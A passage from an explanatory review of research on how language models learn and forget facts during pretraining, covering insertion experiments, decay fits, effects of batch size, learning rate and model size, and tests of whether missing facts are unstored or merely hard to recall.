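A finished model may have forgotten some of what it learned even if it does not show the same early-late difference. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, reran a 50-billion-token stage that follows the main pretraining of OLMo 2 1B. They replaced 0.2% of the text chunks, mostly with documents that the model had not seen, and compared the result with the Allen Institute's own run, which otherwise used the same data in the same order. They paired similar documents, inserted one from each pair by coin flip, and measured how much more it gained in log probability than the one they held back.

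At the end of the run, documents from early in the stage were about as detectable as documents from late in it. A researcher with only the final model would have concluded that nothing had been forgotten. The checkpoints showed that the early documents had in fact lost most of their gain:

| When the document appeared | Gain at its peak (nats per token) | Share left at the end | Gain left at the end |
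|---|---|---|---|
| Before update 4,000 | 0.084 | 21% | 0.018 |
| After update 20,000 | 0.022 | 82% | 0.018 |

The learning rate fell steadily to zero during this stage, so early documents changed the weights much more than late ones did. Those early changes also had more time to fade, and the two effects happened to cancel. (The last column is the product of the two before it.) A different learning-rate schedule would have produced a different final model.

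Papers from arXiv, a repository of scientific papers, became more predictable by 0.042 nats per token even when they were held back from training, apparently because the model had trained on other arXiv papers. Including a paper in the training text added only another 0.023. Without the held-back papers for comparison, most of the gain would have been mistaken for memory of specific papers. But the experiment measures the probability of whole documents, and a document can become slightly less predictable without any fact in it becoming harder to recall.

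### Larger models

In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) provided the first systematic evidence on how model size affects forgetting. They trained models with 125 million to 13 billion weights and measured their next-token accuracy on the training text. The forgetting curves levelled off above zero, at a "forgetting baseline" that was higher for larger models. Names and numbers were also memorised faster than verbs and adjectives, at least in a 355-million-weight model, which is encouraging for the learning of facts. Most of these experiments made many passes over a corpus of only 103 million tokens, so they differ considerably from modern pretraining. Jagielski and colleagues found that size made little difference to forgetting in image models, possibly because even their smallest model was large enough to memorise a great deal.

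Among the Wikipedia models of Gottesman and colleagues, larger ones were better at facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 chunks, but hardly better at rarer facts. The one-billion-weight model saw 3.6 distinct tokens per weight, against about 850 for the smaller Olmo 3 model, so it had much more room for each fact, which should reduce forgetting. But its batches held about 33,000 tokens, against 4.2 million, so each step depended on a much smaller and more erratic sample of text, which should increase forgetting. Because of these differences, the 5.2% can't simply be applied to a model like Olmo 3.

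Studies of larger models have mostly reported total accuracy. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on 1,197 facts in 12 languages, using checkpoints up to step 400,000, or about 1.7 trillion tokens. Accuracy in English reached about 80% after 50,000 steps and then barely changed. The number of documents that mentioned both a fact's subject and its object was a good predictor of whether the model recalled the fact. For English, the threshold that best separated recalled facts from the rest was 108 documents.

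Accuracy can stay flat while a model steadily forgets some facts and learns others, but it still puts an upper limit on how much the model has forgotten. At any later checkpoint, only about 20% of the answers were wrong. Every forgotten fact must be among them, so the model cannot have lost more than about a quarter of the facts it knew at step 50,000. The true figure is probably much lower, since many of those wrong answers must concern facts it never learned. The tested facts were fairly well known, and obscure ones may be less stable.

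Separate counts of gains and losses would settle the matter. Some studies of continued pretraining, in which a finished model trains further on new text, already use them. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) reports both for each set of questions, and measures the loss of old knowledge with questions about the period before the model's original data cutoff. Another such study, *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), found that gains in factual knowledge often reversed while perplexity kept improving. Its models included an OLMo with seven billion weights and a Llama with eight billion, so reversals are not confined to very small models. But these were finished assistants trained repeatedly on chosen documents, which is closer to Liao and colleagues' cramming than to a single pass over the web.

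In still larger models, a different kind of instability can look like forgetting. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested checkpoints of Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion weights. Accuracy was stable on ordinary tests, including broad knowledge questions. On tests designed so that copying a superficial pattern gives the wrong answer, accuracy could collapse and recover within a few checkpoints. In one test, the answers to the worked examples in the prompt were 1, 2 and 3, and the model had to solve the next sum instead of answering 4. The larger model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion.

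Something similar happened with facts. The researchers gave the model about 100 unremarkable biographical details of a historical figure and asked it to identify him and answer further questions, such as who his doctor was. For Adolf Hitler, the larger model identified the person about 90% of the time from 2 trillion tokens onwards, but its accuracy on the further questions swung between 20% and 95% across neighbouring checkpoints. The way the model used the prompt probably changed, since it is unlikely to have lost and relearned the doctor's name each time. Averaging the weights of five successive checkpoints reduced swings of this kind in a related test but did not remove them. Counting lost facts in a large model therefore requires simple, direct questions and comparisons across many neighbouring checkpoints.

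## How fast does a fact fade, and what slows the loss?

Measuring how fast a fact fades requires knowing exactly when the model saw it. Chang and colleagues made this possible by inserting 120 fictional passages into OLMo's pretraining. GPT-4 wrote the passages in the style of Wikipedia, including one about a government of Mars led by a statesman named Zorgon.

### Inserting facts on a schedule

Chang and colleagues tested two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. For the larger model, they resumed training from the checkpoints at steps 40,000, 113,000 and 339,000, after about 177 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They also restored the optimizer's state, which includes the running averages of past gradients it uses to compute updates, because resetting it makes the first steps erratic. They then continued training on text from the original corpus that none of the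 checkpoints had seen. Each step used 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 4.19 million tokens.

The passages formed three groups of 40. The "duplication" group appeared in training ten times, word for word, at intervals of 100 steps. The "paraphrase" group appeared at the same ten steps, but in a different wording each time, and the "once" group appeared only at the first of those steps. Ordinary training then continued for about 1,500 steps.

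At every step, the researchers measured the log probability the model assigned to the phrase that completes an unfinished sentence. They wrote 15 of these sentences, called probes, for each passage. Five memorization probes copied sentences from the passage, five semantic probes reworded the same sentences, and five composition probes required the model to combine statements from different parts of the passage. In one memorization probe, about political reform on Mars, the target phrase was "Zorgon's leadership". Other target phrases, such as "Mars' inhabitants", are easier to guess from the topic, so some of the measured gain may come from familiarity with the passage rather than from knowing a fact. The researchers also did not check whether the model would generate the target phrases itself.

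After each insertion, log probability rose most on memorization probes and least on composition probes. When the wording varied, the gap between the memorization and semantic probes almost disappeared.

### Two measures: effectivity and retainability

Effectivity measures how much a single insertion teaches. With ℓ for the log probability of the target phrase, it is

effectivity = ℓ(peak after the insertion) − ℓ(just before the insertion).

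The peak is the highest value in the 50 steps after the insertion. This window allows for momentum, which keeps 90% of the running average of past gradients at each step. After 50 steps, only about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰) of the insertion's original contribution remains.

Retainability measures how much of the total gain is left t steps after the last peak:

retainability(t) = [ℓ(t steps after the last peak) − ℓ(before the first insertion)] / [ℓ(last peak) − ℓ(before the first insertion)].

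A retainability of 1 means the model has kept the whole gain, and 0 means the phrase is no more probable than before the model saw the passage. Suppose one insertion raises ℓ from −4 to −1, an effectivity of 3 nats, so that the probability of the phrase rises from 2% to 37%. If ℓ later falls to −2.5, retainability is 0.5, but the probability has fallen to 8%. A model can therefore keep half of the gain in log-probability and still stop giving the right answer.

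### The shape of the decline

Plotted against the logarithm of the number of steps, retainability falls along a nearly straight line. The line explains more than 80% of the variation for memorization and semantic probes and more than 65% for composition probes. Its slope is the decay constant a:

change in retainability ≈ −a · log(t₂/t₁).

The paper does not state the base of the logarithm, which greatly affects the speed of the decline, but its other figures show that the base is 10. For semantic probes on paraphrased passages, at the middle checkpoint of the 7-billion-weight model, the slope a is 0.23 and the line reaches zero where "log(Tokens)" is 10.94. In base 10, that is 87 billion tokens, or about 20,800 steps. With natural logarithms, it would be about 56,000 tokens, a small fraction of a single step. The slope is also consistent with base 10. A line that falls by 0.23 per tenfold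 increase in steps and reaches zero at step 20,800 starts at 0.23 × log₁₀(20,800) = 0.99, almost exactly the full gain. With natural logarithms, it would start at 2.3, more than twice the full gain.

For these probes, retainability after t steps is about 0.99 − 0.23 log₁₀(t). The model keeps 76% of its gain after 10 steps, 53% after 100 and 30% after 1,000. It loses more in the first 100 steps than in the next 10,000. The last mention of the Skarvoy lighthouse's designer was at step 400,000, so if this trend continued, the model would lose all of its gain from that mention by about step 421,000.

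Chang and colleagues call this decline a power law, but they fit a different formula. In a power law, retainability is proportional to t⁻ᵇ, so every tenfold increase in steps multiplies the remaining gain by the same factor, and the gain never reaches zero. Their formula subtracts a fixed amount for each tenfold increase, so it eventually reaches zero. The two are hard to tell apart over a short period. A power law that agrees with their formula at steps 10 and 1,000 gives 48% at step 100, where their formula gives 53%. But when their formula reaches zero, the power law still gives 16%, and it gives 8% after a million steps. The difference matters for re-exposure because a small remaining trace could help the model relearn the fact.

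The measurements stop at about 1,500 steps, and the line would reach zero 14 times further out. That point is also very sensitive to the slope, since a = 0.22 instead of 0.23 would move it to about 32,600 steps.

Banaei and colleagues followed documents for longer in the mid-training of a 1-billion-weight model. The first checkpoint after a document's insertion came 495 steps later on average. A document kept 68% of the gain measured at that checkpoint after 1,000 to 2,000 steps, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000 and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. From the same starting point, the line above predicts about 70%, 38% and 11%, while the matching power law predicts 80%, 63% and 51%. The line is much closer, although the last measurement suggests that the decline slows before it reaches zero. The check is rough because the models differ, Banaei and colleagues measured whole documents, and their learning rate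 fell throughout the run.

### Duplicates and paraphrases

The decay constants for the 7-billion-parameter model range from 0.14 to 0.26, so it lost 14 to 26 percentage points of its gain with every tenfold increase in steps.

| Inserted text | Probe | Early checkpoint | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | Memorization | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Duplicates | Semantic | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
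| Duplicates | Composition | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrases | Memorization | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Paraphrases | Semantic | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Paraphrases | Composition | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

Chang and colleagues conclude that knowledge from paraphrases fades more slowly than knowledge from duplicates, and suggest this is one reason that removing duplicate documents from the training text improves models. The table supports the slower fading at the early and middle checkpoints. At the late checkpoint, the semantic constants are equal, and composition faded faster after paraphrases. In the 1-billion-weight model at its middle checkpoint, paraphrased passages faded faster on both memorization and semantic probes. In a later run with smaller batches, duplicates and paraphrases faded at about the same rate. Any effect of wording on the speed of forgetting is therefore small and depends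 on the conditions.

The evidence that wording affects what the model learns is stronger. Duplicates raised the log probability more at first, especially on the exact sentences, but by step 2,000 the two groups were at about the same level.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Octen-WebGR*, training language models to store web addresses in their weights and answer a search query with an identifier for the page that users want. The link between a query and its page is much like the link between a subject and an answer. They gave a model with 0.6 billion weights 16 training examples for each of 3.8 million pages. When the examples were two queries repeated eight times each, the model mostly learned those queries and found the right page for 18.6% of new ones, compared with 30.6% when the examples were 16 different queries.

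*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* also reports that variety helps retention. As the model learned later facts, the log-probability gain declined more for facts taught by one repeated sentence than for facts taught through varied examples. Varied wording is also one of the main ways to repair gaps after pretraining.

### When mentions are too far apart

In the main experiment, each repeated passage appeared every 100 steps, so each new gain built on what remained of the earlier ones. A rare fact may reappear only after the earlier gains have faded. Chang and colleagues estimate the learnability threshold, the longest gap that still allows learning, from the point where the fitted line reaches zero. For the 7-billion-weight model, the estimates range from about 72 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens, depending on the checkpoint, the wording and the type of probe. Well-known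 facts reappear much sooner.

A simple calculation shows that a fact has to return much more often than the threshold suggests for its gains to build up. Assume that every mention adds the same gain and that each gain fades independently along the line worked out above. Just before the next mention, a model that sees the fact every 100 steps would hold the equivalent of about 20 full gains. At one mention every 1,000 steps it would hold 1.8, and at one every 10,000 steps only 0.08. So even if a fact returned twice as often as the threshold requires, its gains would barely accumulate. In a run of 1.41 million steps, like that of the smaller Olmo 3, these three rates amount to about 14,000, 1,400 and 140 mentions.

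Some evidence supports the assumption that gains add up. Banaei and colleagues inserted scientific papers between 1 and 32 times, and the average gain at the end of the stage was almost proportional to the number of copies. The gain from 32 copies was 31 times the gain from one.

Gao, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Learning Under Forgetting*, derive a gradual threshold from a simpler model. At each step, a pattern appears with probability p. If it appears, the memory closes a fraction η of the gap to full strength. Whether or not it appears, the memory then loses a fraction d of its strength. On average, strength settles at

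(1 − d)ηp / [d + (1 − d)ηp]

of its full value. With d = 0.0001 and η = 0.1, a pattern that appears once in 100 steps settles at 91% of full strength, one that appears once in 1,000 steps at 50%, and one that appears once in 10,000 steps at 9%. Once the memory has settled, further training at the same frequency does not strengthen it. Gao and colleagues tested the idea on simulated memories and a small network, and their memories lose a constant share at each step, which Chang and colleagues did not find. Both models nevertheless lead to the same expectation: there should be no sharp boundary between facts that are common enough and facts that are too rare.

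Accuracy on real question-answering data follows the same gradual slope. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, accuracy rose from 25% for questions with about 10 such documents to above 55% for questions with about 10,000. In a manual check of 300 documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question, so the counts overstate how often the text states a fact.

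Questions about rare facts do not seem to be harder in themselves, because when people answered similar questions with the relevant text in front of them, they did best on the rare ones. To test for cause and effect, the researchers deleted about 30% of the corpus, the documents relevant to a sample of questions, and retrained a model with 4.8 billion weights. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on questions that had had few, because the original model had also done badly on them.

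This pattern fits the learnability threshold but does not prove that the threshold causes it, because Kandpal and colleagues tested only finished models. Individual facts could still have a threshold even though accuracy is 25% at about 10 documents. Some answers are guessable, and Chang and colleagues expect the threshold to vary with the number of related facts in the text and whether sources contradict each other. Averaging over facts with different thresholds would produce a smooth curve.

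A model can forget even facts it sees often. Gottesman and colleagues found that their model forgot 5.2% of facts that appeared in more than 1,000 chunks. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, recall of frequent entities rose in the first passes over the text and then fell, while rare entities showed small, short-lived gains or none. Gaps between mentions can explain the weak gains on rare entities, but not the later drop on frequent ones.

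### Batch size

Chang and colleagues repeated the experiment with batches of 128 sequences instead of 2,048. The model learned more from each insertion, presumably because the passage made up a larger share of the batch, but the gains faded faster. For semantic probes on paraphrased passages at the middle checkpoint, the decay constant rose from 0.23 to 0.32, and the estimated number of training tokens before the gain disappeared fell from 87 billion to 2.5 billion.

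Most of that difference comes from the size of the steps, since a step with 128 sequences covers only a sixteenth as many tokens. In steps, the zero point moved from about 20,800 to 9,400, a factor of only 2.2. But tokens are the right unit for a rare fact, because the gap between its mentions depends on the amount of text, not the number of steps. A fact that appears once every 10 billion tokens reappears well before the estimated zero point with the large batch and well after it with the small one.

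The comparison is imperfect because the researchers restarted the optimizer and kept the original learning rate, which developers usually lower for smaller batches. Xu and colleagues scaled the learning rate with the batch size. They trained the 0.6-billion-weight model with between half and four times the usual batch size, then measured how much of the gain remained once the learning rates of the later steps added up to a given total. The share was about the same each time, between 67% and 72%. This suggests that how much old knowledge a step erodes depends on its learning rate, not on how much text it contains. Large batches let the model read more text for the same amount of forgetting. With twice the batch size, a 4-billion-weight model found the right page for 43.5% of trained queries, up from 37.9%.

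### Learning rate and model size

The late checkpoint forgot duplicated passages more slowly because its learning rate was lower (0.000101, compared with 0.000237 at the middle checkpoint). When Chang and colleagues trained all three checkpoints at the same constant rate, the late one no longer forgot more slowly. Later checkpoints also did not gain more from each insertion. A model that has been trained on more text therefore does not seem to be better at learning or retaining new facts.

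Xu and colleagues measure the training that follows an example by adding up the learning rates of all later steps. In one round of training, the right page stayed among the model's top ten answers until this sum reached about 0.29. The model had forgotten about half of the pages at 0.42 and nearly all of them above 0.56. At their peak learning rate of 0.0001, a sum of 0.42 takes 4,200 steps. These values are specific to their task and may not hold in pretraining, but forgetting probably depends on the summed learning rate there too, because the usual optimizers change the weights by an amount roughly proportional to the learning rate.

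A lower learning rate also makes the model learn less from each example. The same researchers ran two versions of a training round with the same examples in the same order. Some query–page pairs came up when the learning rate was at 79% of its peak in one version and 35% in the other. The learning rates of all later steps added up to almost the same total in both. Compared with the model at the start of the round, accuracy on these pairs rose by 6.2 points in the first version and 0.3 in the second. The model retains an example best if it comes late in training but before the learning rate is too low for the model to learn it.

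Model size seems to affect the gain more than the rate of fading. In the experiments of Chang and colleagues, the 7-billion-weight model gained more per insertion than the 1-billion-weight model at the same learning rate. Decay constants are harder to compare because the two models mostly trained at different learning rates. The fairest comparison is between the small model's late checkpoint and the large model's middle checkpoint, which had nearly equal learning rates (0.000230 and 0.000237) and average decay constants of about 0.21.

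Xu and colleagues also found that larger models gained more, over a wider range of sizes. After seeing each pair twice, a model with 0.6 billion weights had gained 1.5 nats per pair, one with 4 billion had gained 3.7 and one with 14 billion had gained 5.5. If two models lose the same share of their gains, the one that gained more still keeps more. This may partly explain why Tirumala and colleagues found that larger models still remembered more once forgetting levelled off.

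### Running out of room or being overwritten

Fading from later training is a form of interference, which can happen even if the model has spare capacity. A model has reached its capacity limit when no setting of its weights could hold all the facts. Loss from interference should depend on how much training follows a fact, while loss from a capacity limit should depend on how many other facts the model holds.

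Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity by training GPT-style models on random strings, which contain no patterns to generalise from. They calculated how many bits are saved by using the trained model to compress its training data. As the data grew, this number rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

At that rate, a model with 7 billion weights could store about 25 billion bits, or 3.15 gigabytes. If Olmo 3's smaller model spread that capacity evenly over its 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining text, it would have about half a bit for each 130-token paragraph. Storing one surname out of a million equally likely ones takes about 20 bits. So a model of this size could not memorise what is new in every paragraph of its training text, even if training never overwrote anything.

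Estimates of how much a model can store depend on how often it sees each fact. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, review experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li in which models stored about 1 bit per weight when they saw each invented fact 100 times, and about 2 bits when they saw it 1,000 times. An earlier group estimated that memorising all of Wikidata would take about a trillion weights. Basareh and colleagues consider that too pessimistic, because the earlier group's models trained for only 50 to 200 passes, while recall kept improving up to about 1,000 passes.

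In their own experiments, they trained very small transformers, the type of network behind language models, for up to 40,000 passes over random facts. The number of facts a model could memorise perfectly, up to 49,920, grew exponentially with the width of the network. But these models also had a separate list of adjustable numbers for every entity. The total size of these lists grew with the number of facts, and they left it out of the growth law. A language model instead builds names from a fixed set of tokens, so the result is weak evidence that language models can store far more facts than earlier work suggested.

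Xu and colleagues tested the two explanations most directly. They trained models on 2, 8 or 32 million pages, showing each query–page pair exactly twice. Models trained on more pages gained less per pair on the first part of the page's identifier, but they also had more training after each pair. Among pairs followed by equal amounts of training, going from 8 to 32 million pages did not reduce the gain, which rose by 0.12 nats on average. The loss therefore came from interference, not from a lack of capacity.

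More repetition also let the same weights store more. After 16 exposures to each pair instead of two, the 0.6-billion-weight model stored 0.69 bits per weight, up from 0.19, and ranked the right page first for 67% of its training queries. A model with 14 billion weights that had seen each pair only twice did so for 64%. The researchers did not find the small model's limit, and they tested web addresses rather than facts in prose, but too few exposures clearly limited their models long before the number of weights did.

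How many facts a model knows depends strongly on its size. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion weights on some 1,300 questions, many of them about obscure facts. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of weights, which explained 91% of the variation. Newer models did no better on these questions than older models of the same size, although they had improved on reasoning tests. Li interprets this as a limit on storage. But larger models also learn more from each mention of a fact, so they would recall more rare facts even if none of the models had reached a storage limit.

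## Is a missing fact erased or only hard to reach?

Recall rises with model size. Li interpreted this as a limit on storage, but it could also happen because small models store many facts that they fail to produce when asked. Distinguishing these explanations requires a different kind of test from those used to rank models.

### What strong models still miss

SimpleQA Verified is a widely used closed-book test, in which models answer 1,000 short questions on subjects from politics to music without search tools. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.1% correctly, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These scores overstate how much models miss in general. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page, the original selection favoured questions that GPT-4 found difficult, and later filtering partly targeted three newer models.

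Scores also depend on how readily a model guesses. When given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2% of the time. In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models that a wrong guess would not be penalized, and it retired its older scores. Among the models it retested, refusals fell from 15% of questions on average to under 1%. A low score from before the change may therefore be due to refusals to guess. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5.1 model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book questions and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones.

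Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* has 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 at its maximum reasoning effort had the highest accuracy, 67%. The same model scored 43 on the company's index, which runs from −100 to 100 and penalises wrong answers but not refusals. If the index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model answered about 24% of the questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered the other 9%. In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

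Even strong models miss about a third of hard factual questions. These scores don't show how many of the missed facts are in the weights.

### Giving the model the original context

Calderon and colleagues designed a test to separate facts a model hasn't stored from facts it has stored but can't recall. They took 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. For each fact, a pipeline built on Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote ten questions and used Google Search to discard ambiguous ones.

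One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped form a Scottish band called Love and Money. To test whether a model has encoded this, the researchers give it the article's text up to his name, and the model has to supply the name. That text covers the band's style, the year and city it formed, and the three members who came from an earlier band, Friends Again, and it ends with the word "bassist". A model trained as an assistant may continue the passage in some other reasonable way, so a second version of the test uses a direct question instead.

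Four more questions come without the passage. Two ask for the bassist and two for the band. Each pair has one question worded much like the article and one in everyday language. The remaining four questions are multiple-choice versions of these four.

The model answers every question eight times, and another language model grades the answers. If c answers are correct and i are incorrect, the grade is

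g = c / (c + i).

A fact is encoded if g is above 0.5 on at least one of the two tests with the passage. The model knows the fact if g is above 0.5 on all four open questions without it. The researchers always measure encoding with thinking switched off, so that the model cannot work out the answer in the text it writes for itself before replying. They measure knowledge both with and without thinking, which gives five profiles:

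- **Encoding failure:** the fact is not encoded, and the model does not know it even with thinking.
- **Recall failure:** the fact is encoded, but the model does not know it even with thinking.
- **Recall with thinking:** the fact is encoded, and the model knows it only with thinking.
- **Direct recall:** the fact is encoded, and the model knows it without thinking.
- **Inference without encoding:** the fact is not encoded, but the model knows it with thinking.

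Calderon and colleagues profiled 13 models, seven of which are in the table. The first four columns of figures are percentages of all facts. The table leaves out inference without encoding, which never exceeds 1% for these models. The last column is direct recall divided by the share of facts that the model encodes.

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recall with thinking | Direct recall | Encoded facts recalled directly |
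|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 | 74 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 | 65 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 56.6 | 61 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 | 47 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 35.3 | 32.8 | 7.4 | 23.6 | 37 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 56.7 | 28.9 | 3.6 | 10.4 | 24 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 6 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encode 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they fail to recall roughly a quarter to a third of all the facts despite having encoded them. In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures drop from 85% to 23% as the models grow from 1 billion to 27 billion weights.

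Calderon and colleagues conclude that a larger model stores more facts but does not necessarily recall them better, because recall failures grow as a share of all facts. But the last column shows that the smallest Gemma recalls 6% of the facts it encodes and the largest recalls 47%, so size improved access as well as storage.

### How much of the gap comes from the scoring rules?

A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes at least one of two tests, but as knowing it only if it passes all of four. If a model passed each test 90% of the time, independently, it would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts and know 0.9⁴ = 66% of them, even though all the questions were equally hard. Results on the same fact are not independent, so the real effect is smaller, but the rules still widen the gap between facts encoded and facts known.

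A fairer comparison uses only the questions that follow the article's order, such as those asking for the bassist. GPT-5 passed both such questions for 83% of the facts it encodes, compared with 65% when it also had to pass the reversed questions. For about one encoded fact in six, then, the model completes the passage but cannot reliably answer a plain question with the same answer. This group is the study's best evidence for facts that are present but hard to reach, and it is about half the size of the headline gap.

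Models' trouble with reversed questions, as in the example of Oasis and the Boardwalk, is known as the reversal curse. GPT-5 passed both reversed questions for 74% of its encoded facts. Calderon and colleagues see this as a problem of recall, because the difficulty disappeared when the questions were multiple choice. For nine of the 13 models, the reversed multiple-choice questions were easier than the direct ones. But the options let a model answer a reversed question in the forward direction. If "Love and Money" is one of the four bands listed, the model only has to go from the band to its bassist, which is the link it read in the article. The result therefore also fits a model that stored the link in only one direction.

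Everyday wording, by contrast, made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons.

Popularity affected recall much more than encoding. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Among the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. The researchers infer that rare facts are difficult mainly because they are harder to recall.

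That inference is weaker than it looks from the percentages, because nearly all the facts are encoded. Encoding failure rises elevenfold between popular and rare facts, from 0.5% to 5.5%, while recall failure rises only 2.4-fold. For facts so rare that well under 95% of them are encoded, encoding failure might be the larger problem, as it is for the small Gemma models.

### Could the passage give the answer away?

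A model that completes a passage correctly may have guessed the answer from hints in the hundred words of context. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by choosing answers that the context does not contain and that they judged hard to guess. The smallest Gemma succeeds on only 14% of the facts, so the passages are not easy for every model to complete.

But a large model can also guess better than a small one, because it knows more about related subjects. For example, one question is about which institution received the fossil Apex on loan in December 2024. Someone who knows which museums exhibit famous fossils could guess the American Museum of Natural History without having read about the loan. When the pass mark was raised from 0.5 to 0.99, so that practically every answer had to be correct, the strongest models still counted as having encoded nearly all the facts. This makes lucky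 guesses a less likely explanation, but a model could still be guessing if it is confident enough to give the same correct answer nearly every time.

A direct control would be to test the models on passages in the same style about events after their training data ended. The success rate there would measure guessing, and subtracting it would give a better estimate of what the models have stored. Success on the Bobby Paterson passage is much stronger evidence of a stored fact than success on the fossil passage, because nothing in the context narrows down the bassist's name.

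The choice of Wikipedia also limits the conclusion, because models see its articles unusually often, and the Google Search filter favoured facts that the web states clearly. The commercial models' training data are secret, so the researchers have to assume that the text was included at all. A fact that one local newspaper reported once might well leave nothing for the context test to find, since Chang and colleagues' fictional facts lost much of their gain within a thousand steps.

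The study also covers only finished models, so it cannot show whether any of the facts were ever easier to recall. Testing the saved checkpoints of an open model such as Olmo 3 on the same ten questions would show how many of its recall failures involve facts it could recall earlier in training.

### Does thinking find facts or work them out?

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts they could not recall directly. It helped most where recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones, and GPT-5 gained 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones.

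It is not obvious why thinking helps models recall facts that need no reasoning. In models trained to think, the gain doesn't seem to come from more varied answers that are sometimes right by luck. Thinking made the right answer more consistent across the eight attempts, and extra variety would have made it less consistent. The larger Gemma models, which think only because the prompt tells them to, did become less consistent, and the largest recovered only about a fifth of its unrecalled facts.

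Calderon and colleagues prefer the explanation that thinking helps the model find a stored fact, for instance because the model writes down related details that resemble the original context. The alternative they consider is that the model deduces the answer. It might reason, for example, that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played. Their main evidence that thinking helps the model find stored facts is that it recovered under 20% of the facts that were not encoded.

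This difference is suggestive, but it doesn't rule out deduction. A model that can complete the paragraph about Oasis probably knows many related facts too, so the encoded facts are also the ones it could most easily work out. The counting rule also inflates recovery. A fact that a model gets wrong without thinking and right with thinking counts as recovered, but a fact that it gets right without thinking and wrong with thinking still counts as directly recalled. Some recovered facts will therefore be borderline cases that the model got right on a second try.

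### Answers that show only inside the network

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for stored facts in the network's internal computations. They tested three open assistants with 7 to 9 billion weights (Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2) on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and had another language model grade them. If the answer in their answer key was not among the samples, they added it.

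They then measured how well different scoring methods rank the right answers above the wrong ones. For a given question and method,

K = (pairs of a right and a wrong answer ranked in the correct order) / (all such pairs).

External methods use only the model's output probabilities, including the probability of the answer itself and the probability that the model responds "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal method is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on other questions. It uses the network's internal values for a question and a candidate answer to predict whether the answer is right.

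One example question is which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. Pairing each of the two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with each of the four wrong ones makes eight pairs. Gemma 2 assigns "BMW" a probability of 0.76, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. The right answer ranks higher in only three of the eight pairs, so K is 0.375. The probe ranks both right answers above all four wrong ones, so its K is 1, even though "Volvo Buses" never appeared among the 1,000 answers.

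The probe beat every external method for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, its K was 40% higher in relative terms than that of the best external method. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the probe gave the right answer a higher score than every wrong one, although the model had not produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts.

Hidden knowledge of this kind explains a minority of these models' mistakes. With ordinary generation, they answered 21% of the questions correctly on average. When the researchers always included the right answer among the candidates and let the probe choose, accuracy rose only to 32%. A better probe might score higher, but this result fits the profiles of the small Gemma 3 models, which failed to encode many facts.

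The size of the effect also depends on which external methods the internal one is compared with. Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge as hidden only if an internal method beats every possible external one, and they tried three. Llama's gap was small largely because asking it to judge an answer worked much better than relying on it to produce one. Calderon and colleagues suggest that knowledge that seems detectable only inside the network may appear in the model's answers when the prompt gives the right context. If so, both groups have measured the same stored facts in different ways. Gekhman and colleagues used only one wording for each question, so their results don't rule this out.

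### Facts that fail every question

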